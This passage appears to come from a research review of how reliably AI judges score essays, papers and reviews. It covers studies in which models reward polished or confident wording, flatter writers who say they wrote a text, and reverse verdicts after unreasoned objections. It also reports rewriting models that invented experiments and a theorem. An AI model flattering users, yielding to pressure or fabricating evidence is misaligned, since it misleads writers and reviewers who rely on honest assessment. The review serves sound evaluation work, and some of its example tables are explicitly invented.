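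Results also vary by model. Llama's penalty for informal essays was 0.7 points larger than Qwen's on the same texts, and Walsh and Ivan warn that models less capable than theirs may be worse at handling spelling errors. The RAND test used only ten PERSUADE essays, too few to show how current models compare.

The type of surface edit also matters. Random typing errors don't resemble anyone's natural writing, and a capable model can usually recover the intended words. Informal or second-language phrasing, however, is a recognisable style. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate informal language with poor content because the two often appear together in their training data. If so, a judge could ignore thousands of scrambled letters but still give a pupil a lower score for using informal words such as "gotta".

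It is also hard to change one feature of a text at a time. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), which studies what happens inside essay-scoring models, used a language model to damage only the spelling and punctuation of an essay, but the model also removed some capital letters. The non-native versions of an answer usually change articles, tenses and word order together, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

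A school should therefore test a judge, including the Acuity system, with its own rubric and with edits that resemble how its pupils write. About a fifth of the students in Walsh and Ivan's sample did not describe their English as native or near-native, but none of the experiments included answers rewritten in second-language English.

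## Results for research papers

Research papers suit surface-edit tests better than pupils' essays do, because the prose can change while the data, equations and tables stay the same. Four teams published such tests of AI reviewers in 2026. Baumann and colleagues, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model rewrite whole papers once. Li and colleagues reworded only the abstract, and Yang and colleagues revised each paper's framing and prose several times. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *When AI reviews science*, made the main claims more cautious or bolder.

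| | Papers | What changed | AI reviewers | Change in score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 submissions to ICLR 2026 | The whole text, once | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | The abstract | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | +1.31 and +0.88, counting successes only |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 unpublished preprints | Framing and prose, repeatedly | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | +1.21 |
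| Wang and colleagues | 100 submissions to ICLR 2025 | Main claims, made more cautious | Gemini 2.5, GPT 5.1 | −0.39 |

### How far the scores moved

Baumann and colleagues tested 24 combinations of reviewer, rewriting model and instructions, and the rise in scores was statistically significant in nearly all of them. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. GPT models did all the rewriting, so self-preference may explain part of the rise.

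Li and colleagues report much larger gains, but only for papers whose scores clearly rose. They tested three kinds of rewritten abstract for each paper, with eight AI reviews of each version. They counted a rewrite as successful if the average score rose and a one-sided test gave a p-value below 0.05. At least one of the three rewrites succeeded for about 38% of the papers, and the reported gains of 1.31 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.88 points (GPT 5.4 Mini) are averages over those papers. If the other papers' scores had not changed, the average gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT.

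Taking the best of three rewrites also makes a false positive more likely. If the rewrites had no effect, up to 14% of papers (1 − 0.95³) would pass the test at least once. The 38% is well above that, so the effect is real for a sizeable minority of papers. Li and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers had some increase, significant or not, but this figure means little because, with four equally good versions of a paper, one of the three rewrites would get the highest average up to three times in four.

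Li and colleagues also tried one kind of rewrite on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Gemini's scores rose significantly for four papers and GPT's for one. A test at the 5% level produces about one significant result in 20 by chance, so the GPT result is not evidence of an effect. They suggest that the rewrites had less effect here because the abstract was only about 1.5% of these longer papers, compared with 3.5% of the conference papers.

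Among the conference papers, scores rose significantly for more than half of those that an AI reviewer had first rated below 4, compared with under 30% of those first rated between 4 and 7. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a paper whose first average was low by chance will tend to score higher the next time, whether or not its abstract changes.

Yang and colleagues report averages over all their papers, which makes their result easier to interpret. They made presentation-only revisions. These change a paper's framing and prose but are meant to leave its methods, data and results alone. The average score rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. About three-quarters of the papers gained at least a full point.

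On a smaller set of papers, they compared their method with lighter revisions:

| Revision | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Repeated revision with the full method | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The top row shows the results of repeating Baumann and colleagues' experiment with Claude as both rewriter and reviewer. The gains are somewhat smaller than the original 0.45. The gains from rewording the abstract are close to the 0.3 to 0.5 points estimated above, although the models and rewording method were different.

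Yang and colleagues kept the version of each paper that got the best reviews, so some of the 1.21 points comes from picking scores that were high by chance. Repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the model, and each version's score was the average of three reviews. With that much noise, picking the best of eight equally good versions would add only about 0.1 to 0.25 points.

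Having a different model review the final versions is a better check, since it played no part in choosing them. Its scores were still 0.88 points higher on average than for the originals, compared with 1.42 points for the same papers when the model that had guided the revisions reviewed them. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 points, so some revisions raised one reviewer's scores much more than another's.

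Polishing sentences helped less than changing how a paper presented its contribution. Rounds of revision that included polishing produced a new best version 28% of the time, compared with 31% for all rounds. For rounds that included the two most successful kinds of reframing, the rates were 45% and 49%. These rates do not isolate the effect of each edit, because a round usually combined several edits and the system chose them based on the paper's reviews.

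The AI reviewers gave some weight to missing evidence. If a paper lacked important experiments, for example because it used only one dataset, its score levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 no matter how many times the system revised it. On the study's review form, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it.

### Whether only the presentation changed

Baumann and colleagues examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite had added an experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another had added a theorem that the original paper did not contain or prove. A reviewer who sees only the paper cannot know that an experiment never took place, and a paper with an extra experiment would normally deserve a higher score. So the 0.45 points measure the effect of unsupervised rewriting by a model, including its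 inventions, rather than the effect of presentation. It is unclear how many of the 60 papers contained inventions, because the researchers inspected only papers with large gains.

Yang and colleagues prohibited changes to the evidence and then had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The annotators scored how well each aspect of the paper had stayed the same, from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved):

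| Aspect | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 pairs reached the threshold the researchers had set for preserved content. They conclude that the core scientific content survived, and they attribute the low scores to narrative framing. But a paper's main claims are part of its content, so it is fairer to say that the experiments stayed the same while the claims about them often changed.

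That makes the 1.21-point gain harder to interpret. If a revised paper claimed more on the same evidence, a careful reviewer should have lowered its score, so the AI reviewer's error is larger than the gain. If the revision toned down an exaggerated claim, which was one of the permitted edits, the paper deserved some of its gain. Sorting the changed claims by whether they became stronger or weaker would show which happened more often.

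Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving everything after the abstract unchanged. For one of their three kinds of rewrite, they also used a model to check that the new abstract meant the same as the old one. Their merit-based definition requires that human experts would rate the two versions about equally, which they assumed without asking any experts.

### Cautious and confident wording

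Wang and colleagues compared three rewordings of each paper's main claims with the original. The 100 papers included equal numbers of rejections, ordinary acceptances and acceptances at two higher grades.

| Wording of the claims | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The neutral version serves as a control and shows that rewording the claims had little effect by itself. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, and the best papers lost about as much as the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues describe the scores for bold wording as nearly identical to the originals, but both drops in the table are statistically significant. GPT 5.1 deducted almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording, so the average of 0.39 describes Gemini's behaviour better than GPT's. For comparison, telling the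 reviewers that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.72 points.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the same question in October 2026 with newer models, using the confident and cautious rewrites of the 504 ICLR 2026 papers in their sample. They chose reviewer models whose training data ended before 2026, so that the data could not include the conference's acceptance decisions.

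| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.8 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions significantly more often. Gemini's preference looks weak partly because its scores were noisy. Its repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for most other reviewers.

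A small difference in score can change many decisions. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%. Its average score was close to 4.5, which made such reversals likely. Its scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, at 0.882 on the paper's measure of agreement, compared with 0.835 between one human and another. A conference that chose its AI reviewer by agreement with people would therefore have picked one of the models most affected by cautious wording.

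The results from Macharla Vasu and colleagues are better evidence that AI reviewers penalize caution than that they reward confident rhetoric, which is what the researchers conclude. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones, so the originals were already close to the confident end of the range. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores every time, while removing emphatic words made a significant difference only with Claude.

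This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that boldness did not raise scores. It also suggests that moderate hedging does little harm, since the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues added a net 23 hedging words per paper and still scored higher.

The same researchers compared versions written in the style of native and non-native speakers of English, and no reviewer showed a significant preference. To check that the edits were noticeable, they told three reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favored the native-style version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, so similarity between the styles does not explain the lack of a preference under ordinary instructions. That lack of a preference is more encouraging than the penalties of 0.90 and 1.35 points that older models gave to essays with non-native phrasing. But the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors,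 so the test does not cover the mistakes that many second-language authors make.

### Whether the better presentation deserved a better score

A clearer paper may deserve a higher score, so these results may not reflect a fault in the AI reviewers. In an experiment by Feld and colleagues, economists scored professionally edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale than the unedited versions.

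Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but they reply that their rewrites involved no new experiments and no human oversight, and that authors who submit text they have not checked risk plagiarism and misconduct. They add that automatic rewriting makes papers more alike, with the average similarity between papers' abstracts and introductions rising from 0.497 to 0.529. These are good reasons for a conference to discourage automatic rewriting, but they do not show that the higher scores were undeserved. The gain of 0.45 points is also about the size of the economists' reward for editing. Given this and the invented experiments, the study is weak evidence that AI reviewers overvalue presentation.

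Yang and colleagues reply more convincingly that, while clarity can earn credit, the reviewers also rated the science higher. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the new review listed this as a strength, although it still mentioned the narrow scope. The overall score rose from 3 to 6, and the scores for soundness and contribution also rose.

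The overall pattern across the 500 papers is consistent with this case, which would prove little by itself. The average gain was about three times what the economists gave for professional editing, yet sentence polishing, the edit most like professional editing, was among the least effective. The reviewers' comments also did not always support their scores. In 15.8% of the rounds in which a paper's overall score rose, the criticism of its weaknesses became harsher. Clarity might account for a few tenths of a point and the changed claims for some more, but together they probably don't justify the whole gain. The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact figure of 1.21 but does not overturn the finding.

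Scores rose more for soundness and contribution than for presentation. Li and colleagues also point out that their new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, and that one kind of rewrite was slightly less fluent. They measured fluency by how well an old language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text, which is a poor measure of clarity because a clear sentence about a surprising result can be hard to predict. The soundness scores are more convincing, because the reviewers had the full paper both times and a new abstract cannot make the paper's experiments any sounder. This result also holds up, though only for a minority of papers.

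The penalty for cautious wording has little to do with polish. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the reviewers praised the presentation of the confident versions more, but changes in that praise were almost unrelated to changes in the score (a correlation of 0.04). The reviewers also assessed the methods, theory and contribution of the confident versions more favourably.

There is strong evidence that AI reviewers penalise heavy hedging, but it does not yet show that they mark down ordinary careful authors. Authors who hedge nine times as often as usual seem to doubt their own results, and a reviewer could reasonably take that into account. Testing several amounts of hedging would show whether the penalty begins at levels that real authors use.

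None of these studies had human reviewers score the original and revised papers, which would answer the objection most directly. The annotators who compared the revised preprints judged whether the content was the same, not which paper was better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe two related experiments on people. In the first, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. In the second, a simulated peer review, Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest association between writing style and the reviewers' recommendations.

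So style affects human reviewers too, and they might also raise their scores for the revised preprints. If they raised them by a full point, people and models would share the fault. The economists' experimental design would suit a test of this, but the test would need many reviewers because human scores are so inconsistent. Across all ICLR 2026 submissions, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two people's scores for the same paper.

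The most recent reviewers in any of these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their makers have since released stronger models. These may do better, but the results so far show no steady improvement. Repeated revision raised the scores given by Sonnet 4.5 slightly less than those given by Sonnet 4, but cautious wording strongly affected the newer Sonnet 4.6.

### Polished reviews

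Language models also score the reviews themselves, for example to compare reviews by people with reviews by AI. In the November 2026 version of *Judging a Review by its Cover*, 23 of the 29 measures shifted significantly when a model reworded the reviews, and only six stayed within the tolerance.

The measures come from four earlier systems, and the same rewrites moved them in opposite directions:

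| Measure | System | Scale | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall depth | ReviewEval | 0 to 1 | +0.06 |
| Analytical depth | ScholarPeer | 1 to 10 | −1.19 |
| Constructiveness | RottenReviews | 0 to 5 | +0.31 |
| Constructive value | ScholarPeer | 1 to 10 | −0.71 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the polished reviews really were better. Rewording cannot have made the same reviews both deeper and shallower, so at least one of the two depth measures must be responding to the wording. ScholarPeer compares each review with one written by a person, and the paper plausibly suggests that rewording by a model may make a review look less like the human one. Comparing reviews with human work often guards against a judge's biases, but it may have introduced one here.

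The size of the shifts is more informative than the number of measures that failed, because the tolerance for each measure was 0.2 standard deviations of its own score changes. Measures whose score changes varied more therefore had wider tolerances. A count of the insights in a review could shift by 0.9 and still pass, while a measure of the use of examples, scored from 0 to 1, failed with a shift of only 0.018.

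The six that passed are also less secure than they seem, because three of them were classified differently when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini, the main judge. The three whose classification didn't change were the count of insights, the count of insights an author could act on, and a score based on how actionable the insights were. All three depend on identifying particular points in the review, while broad ratings such as fairness failed with both judges. A conference that used RottenReviews to compare its reviewers would probably rate those who polish their reviews with a chatbot as more constructive, even if they made the same points as everyone else.

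## Testing the feedback a writer receives

People who show a draft to a language model often want comments more than a score. They usually say something about the draft too, perhaps that they wrote it or that they followed the last round of advice, and some argue with the verdict. If these remarks, which don't change the text, shift the evaluation towards what the writer seems to want to hear, the model is showing feedback sycophancy.

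### Changing what the writer says about the text

To test whether a judge's feedback depends on what the request says about the writer, the tester sends the same essay several times and changes one sentence of the request. "I wrote this essay" and "A stranger wrote this essay" differ only in authorship. To test the effect of pride, the tester can compare "I wrote this essay" with "I wrote this essay and I'm proud of it". The first request has to state authorship because "I'm proud of it" also reveals who the writer is. Each request goes into a new conversation so that earlier comments can't affect later ones, and the tester repeats each request to measure how much the comments vary when nothing changes. Essays with a planted flaw work best, because the tester can check whether the comments still mention it.

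Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of this test on five models that are now out of date. The texts were solutions to mathematics problems, 400 poems, and 300 short arguments, each written by a model told to hide a logical error in it. The researchers asked for comments on each text alone, then asked again with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 picked the more positive of the two comments. If the added sentence had no effect, GPT-4 would pick the second comment about half the time. The models tended to be more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

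One of the arguments explained why the sun looks white from space. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 said it rested on "a flawed premise", namely that sunlight contains a mixture of all colours. When the user liked it, Claude 2 called the same premise accurate and the reasoning valid.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o compared each pair of comments in both orders, and the percentages leave out ties.

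| What the user said | More positive than with no statement | The same, when told to put accuracy before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The feedback was more positive when users said they had written the text, but changed little when they said they had not. Telling the model to put accuracy first removed much of the flattery but hardly reduced its tendency to echo a user's dislike. Even with that instruction, the model was more negative in 93% of comparisons when the user said they disliked the text, so writers who criticize their own work may get unfairly harsh comments.

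These percentages show how often the feedback became more positive, but not by how much, so a slightly warmer opening sentence counts the same as a change from a negative verdict to a positive one.

A judge can also please the writer by leaving out criticism, which is harder to notice than extra praise. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models judged the same account of experiences, actions or opinions less critically when the user presented it as their own, and that emotional context strengthened the effect. The models withheld negative judgments more often than they softened them. Nobody seems to have repeated this with drafts, but the finding is a reason to count the criticisms a judge leaves out when writers say they are proud of their work.

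The exact wording of the statement matters too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the user's choice 32 percentage points less often when the sentence ended in "right?" and 14 points more often when it ended in "maybe?". Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A tester who tried only "This essay is good, right?" might therefore conclude that the writer's opinion doesn't sway a judge, when a plain statement of pride would.

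Parikh also found that rewording the neutral question could reverse the apparent effect of "right?". Comparing "I wrote this" with "A stranger wrote this" is safer than comparing either with a request that doesn't mention the writer.

### Claiming to have followed the advice

A writer can also say that a draft has improved when it hasn't. To test whether this claim affects the feedback, the tester gets comments on an essay, then resubmits it unchanged, with surface edits only, and with one of the criticised weaknesses repaired. The tester sends each version with one of two messages, "Here is my essay" or "I've followed your advice". No published study seems to have run this test, so the scores below are invented.

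| | "Here is my essay" | "I've followed your advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Surface edits only | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Missing evidence added | 4.8 | 5.0 |

When a pupil falsely claims to have added the evidence, the unchanged essay's score rises by 0.5 points. The score rises by 0.8 points when the pupil adds the evidence without mentioning it, and by 1 point when the pupil adds it and says so.

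The judge's comments may be more informative than its scores. The tester should record whether the judge repeats its criticism of the missing evidence, whether it notes that the draft is unchanged, and whether it praises a nonexistent improvement. False praise is the worst outcome because the pupil will stop working on a weakness that is still there.

The tester should run this test both in the original conversation and in a new one. In the original conversation, the judge can compare the drafts and should report if they are identical. In a new conversation, it has no earlier draft to check the claim against, so it should assess only the text it is given.

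The closest evidence comes from FelloFish, the German feedback tool, which usually rated the same text higher when it was submitted as a revision than as a new first draft. In that test, though, the tool was never told that its advice had been followed.

Studies of real revisions cannot settle whether language model evaluations track quality or surface edits. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers rescored rejected papers that had been revised in response to the reviewers' comments. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers by language models. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement in the papers. Some may also be regression to the mean, because the study revised only papers that had scored low the first time.

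Even when a writer truthfully reports having followed the advice, that is weak evidence that the text improved. *Review Arcade* (2026) put papers through ten rounds of AI review and editing, with instructions not to make any profound changes to the content. The AI reviewer's score rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%.

### Objecting without giving a reason

In this test, the judge gives its verdict and the tester replies "I don't agree" without saying why. The objection contains no information about the essay, so the verdict should stay the same. But if the writer points out that the judge overlooked a paragraph, the judge should look again.

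The tester needs to compare how the judge responds to an objection with how it responds to a neutral request, such as "Please look at the essay again", which shows how often the judge changes its score without an objection. It also helps to object in both directions, because a judge that raises its score after "That's too harsh" and lowers it after "That's too generous" is adjusting the score to match the writer's objections.

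Sharma and colleagues tried a similar challenge in 2023 with factual questions. After the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) applied the idea to judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by then, each compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the request changed two of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the user favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed, and 74% changed when the user said that outside experts disagreed.

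Where human preferences were available, 64% of the changes moved away from them. That is roughly what random changes would do. The judges had agreed with people on 68% of the pairs at first, and they abandoned 45% of those verdicts and 54% of the others, so the harmful share is

(0.68 × 0.45) ÷ (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54) = 0.64.

If the judges had changed verdicts at random, the harmful share would have been 68%. The challenges therefore did very little to help the judges find their mistakes.

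The 49% figure is less certain. In a second experiment, the user favoured one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had chosen, and only 19.4% of the verdicts changed. The published figures imply that the judges changed about 18% of their verdicts when the user disagreed and 21% when the user agreed. These rates are hard to reconcile with 49% in the experiment where the user always disagreed. When a series of challenges began with an expression of doubt, the closest match to an objection without a reason, that first challenge changed about 10% of 59 verdicts.

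*Jagged Judges* (2026), which researchers at Meta published in August, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper reports that verdicts flipped 25 to 71% of the time under fixed pushback. That range matches its results for yes-or-no questions when the user claimed that independent reviewers disagreed, and repeated the claim for ten turns. Mild doubt had less effect:

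| | Changed after one objection | Changed after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.5% | 12.3% |

A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points, so the 0.5% excludes one-point rises, which a pupil would notice. Without any pressure, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but sustained pressure changed 44% of its verdicts. A judge that is consistent without pressure may therefore still give way to an objection.

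The researchers chose borderline cases. On one set of yes-or-no safety questions, ten turns of mild doubt changed 28.0% of verdicts on the borderline cases and 19.6% on an ordinary sample. Verdicts were least stable when the task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, where mild doubt eventually changed 41% of the yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers did not test essay marking, but it may be similarly unstable, since it also depends on impressions of style that the judge cannot quickly check.

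There is less evidence on written work. Wang and colleagues found that AI reviewers of research papers gave in to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), AI reviewers performed worse after reading authors' rebuttals, which the paper tentatively attributes to sycophancy. But real rebuttals usually contain arguments, and some of those may have misled the reviewers.

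*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests a way to test whether a judge changes its verdict because of the writer's argument or because the writer objected. The models in the study accepted an argument more often when a user gave it as a rebuttal than when they saw it alongside their original answer. For an essay, the tester can start a new conversation and present the judge's verdict and the writer's objection as the opinions of two readers. If the judge rejects the objection there but accepts it from the writer, something other than the argument persuaded it.

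### Matching the comments on two versions

Suppose a judge comments on the pupil's paragraph about closing the high street, and then on a paraphrase that careful readers consider equally good. The tester lists the criticisms in each set of comments and matches those that make the same point.

| Comments on the original | Comments on the paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six summer weekends may not show what would happen in winter | A summer trial says little about winter trade | Kept |
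| Some people cannot walk from the station car park | You might add a word about people who find walking hard | Kept, but softened |
| You don't say how much more the shops took | | Lost |
| You give no source for the claim about pollution | | Lost |
| | You don't explain how the shops would get deliveries | Added |

*Position* (2025), which proposes ways to use AI in peer review, uses a second language model to match AI comments with human ones, then calculates recall and precision. The same measures can compare the comments on the original text with those on its paraphrase. Two of the four weaknesses named for the original reappear for the paraphrase, so recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. The paraphrase received three weaknesses in total, including those two, so precision is 2 ÷ 3 = 67%.

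To allow for chance differences, the tester should collect several sets of comments on each version and count how often each weakness appears. With ten sets for each, the invented results might be:

| Weakness | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only in summer | 9 | 9 |
| People who cannot walk far | 8 | 7 |
| No figures for takings | 5 | 4 |
| No source on pollution | 8 | 2 |
| Deliveries | 3 | 4 |

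The judge mentions the missing figures only about half the time for either version, so losing that comment once doesn't show that the paraphrase changed the feedback. But the paraphrase still gives no source, and the judge has almost stopped pointing this out.

To put a number on the whole set, let p be the share of comments on the original that name a weakness, and q the share for the paraphrase. The average number of weaknesses lost between one set of comments and another is

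original to paraphrase: Σ p(1 − q) = 1.45

original to original: Σ p(1 − p) = 0.87.

Paraphrasing therefore removes about 0.6 criticisms from this writer's feedback beyond those that disappear by chance, and the pollution comment accounts for most of that. Ten sets for each version are too few to be sure. An exact test of 8 against 2 gives a p-value of 0.02, but with five weaknesses to check, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01. If the same proportions held over 20 sets for each version, the p-value would be below 0.001.

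If the matching model fails to match two comments that make the same point, the tester counts one weakness as lost and another as added, which makes the comments look less consistent than they are. Matching the repeated comments on the original in the same way shows how much of the apparent change comes from such errors. The tester should not tell the matching model which version each comment came from.

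Vague comments have the opposite effect, since "add more evidence" would match a comment on almost any essay. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation, uses shuffled reviews to check whether a model's feedback is specific. A tester can run the same check by comparing the comments on the high-street essay with those on a different essay. If they overlap nearly as much as the comments on the two versions of the high-street essay do, the judge is probably giving every writer the same advice.

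Strengths need to be matched across reviews too, because a weakness in the first review can reappear as a strength in the second. Yang and colleagues describe a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 after a revision that changed only its presentation. The first review listed six weaknesses. Three were missing from the second review, including one that was now listed as a strength, and the other three were milder. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and without repeated reviews of the original paper, we can't tell how many of the three missing weaknesses would have disappeared without the revision.

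### Changing the tone but not the assessment

Some differences in feedback are desirable. If a short story has ten problems, a nervous beginner may need encouragement and to hear about the two most important ones, while a professional novelist may want all ten stated bluntly.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model engaging with someone's view from adopting it. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge badly, the model can say it understands the appeal and then name the poem's flaws. The researchers took online forum comments telling someone they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite the comments to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments still scored as more sycophantic on the usual measures.

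One of those measures was adapted from Sharma and colleagues' comparison of which comment is more positive. Some of the 79.5% that Naveed and Fain found after "I wrote" may therefore be harmless warmth. Claude 2's comments on the sunlight argument were not, since they disagreed about whether a premise was true. To separate the two, the tester can match the weaknesses in the comments that follow "I wrote this" and "A stranger wrote this". Let W(x, r) be the weaknesses that the judge finds in a text x for a reader r, with a severity for each. The condition is

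W(x, r₁) = W(x, r₂),

however differently the judge words them.

This test is harder to apply to short feedback, because comments that name only two of ten problems will seem to have lost eight. The tester can instead check whether the feedback still includes the most serious weakness and still makes it sound serious. Omitting minor problems is a matter of emphasis, but omitting the one that makes the argument fail misleads the writer about the draft.

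Some facts about the writer change the standard for judging the essay. For example, "I'm nine" matters if the rubric sets a different level for each age. "It's due in an hour" affects which problems are worth fixing first but not how good the essay is, and "I'm proud of it" should affect only the tone of the feedback.

A kinder tone in feedback may improve the writer's mood more than the draft. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) reports that writers who received an AI-written positive summary along with their feedback thought their revisions were better, but two independent raters found no significant difference in quality.

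Naveed and Fain's study, from November 2026, included a similar comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user almost no matter what. In the writing task, 198 people each drafted two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the emails from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.30 points on average, with no significant difference between the four versions of the assistant. Emails written with the accuracy-first version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the ordinary version, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. That interval includes a difference of more than half the average improvement, so the study doesn't show that sycophantic feedback is harmless. The emails were also simple enough that many people may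 not have needed much help.

A separate group of 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistant and rated it on five-point scales. They rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The more sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement.

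Isley and colleagues' results suggest that how a comment is delivered matters a great deal. They asked 200 people to compare forum comments with receptive versions that reached the same verdict, and people rated the receptive versions 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for comments originally written by a language model. The comments concerned personal conflicts, and writers may react differently to criticism of their work.

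People also seem to like agreement itself. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated sycophantic advice about their conflicts 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic advice and trusted it more, even though it left them less willing to repair the relationship. A company that judges its feedback tool by pupils' ratings could easily reward comments that agree with pupils over comments that help them write better.

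Information meant to adjust the tone of feedback can also affect the assessment. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correcting. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. The questions included users' claims about their own work. Isley and colleagues likewise found that simply telling a model to be receptive can make it more deferential. The model's assessment stayed independent when it was made first and the reply was then worded for the reader.

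## Finding why a judge reacts to surface edits, and correcting it

Having the judge assess the writing before it words its reply helps when information about the reader biases the judge. A judge that gives polished essays higher marks needs a different fix, which depends on the cause. It could be reacting to the essay's length, layout, predictable wording or resemblance to the judge's own writing. Polishing with a chatbot often changes all four at once, so the tester needs edits that change them one at a time.

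| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add sentences that say nothing new | The longer version scores higher |
| Layout | Turn paragraphs into bullet points without changing the words | The bulleted version scores higher |
| Predictable wording | Compare two equally good paraphrases, one easier for the judge to predict | The more predictable one scores higher |
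| Self-preference | Have two models judge their own and each other's texts | Each model favours its own text more than the other model does |

### Length and layout

Extra length can raise a score because the judge treats length as a sign of quality, or because the judge misses more flaws in a longer text. To find out which, the tester pads both a sound essay and a flawed one. Both scores should rise by a similar amount if the judge rewards length itself, but only the flawed essay's score should rise if the padding hides flaws.

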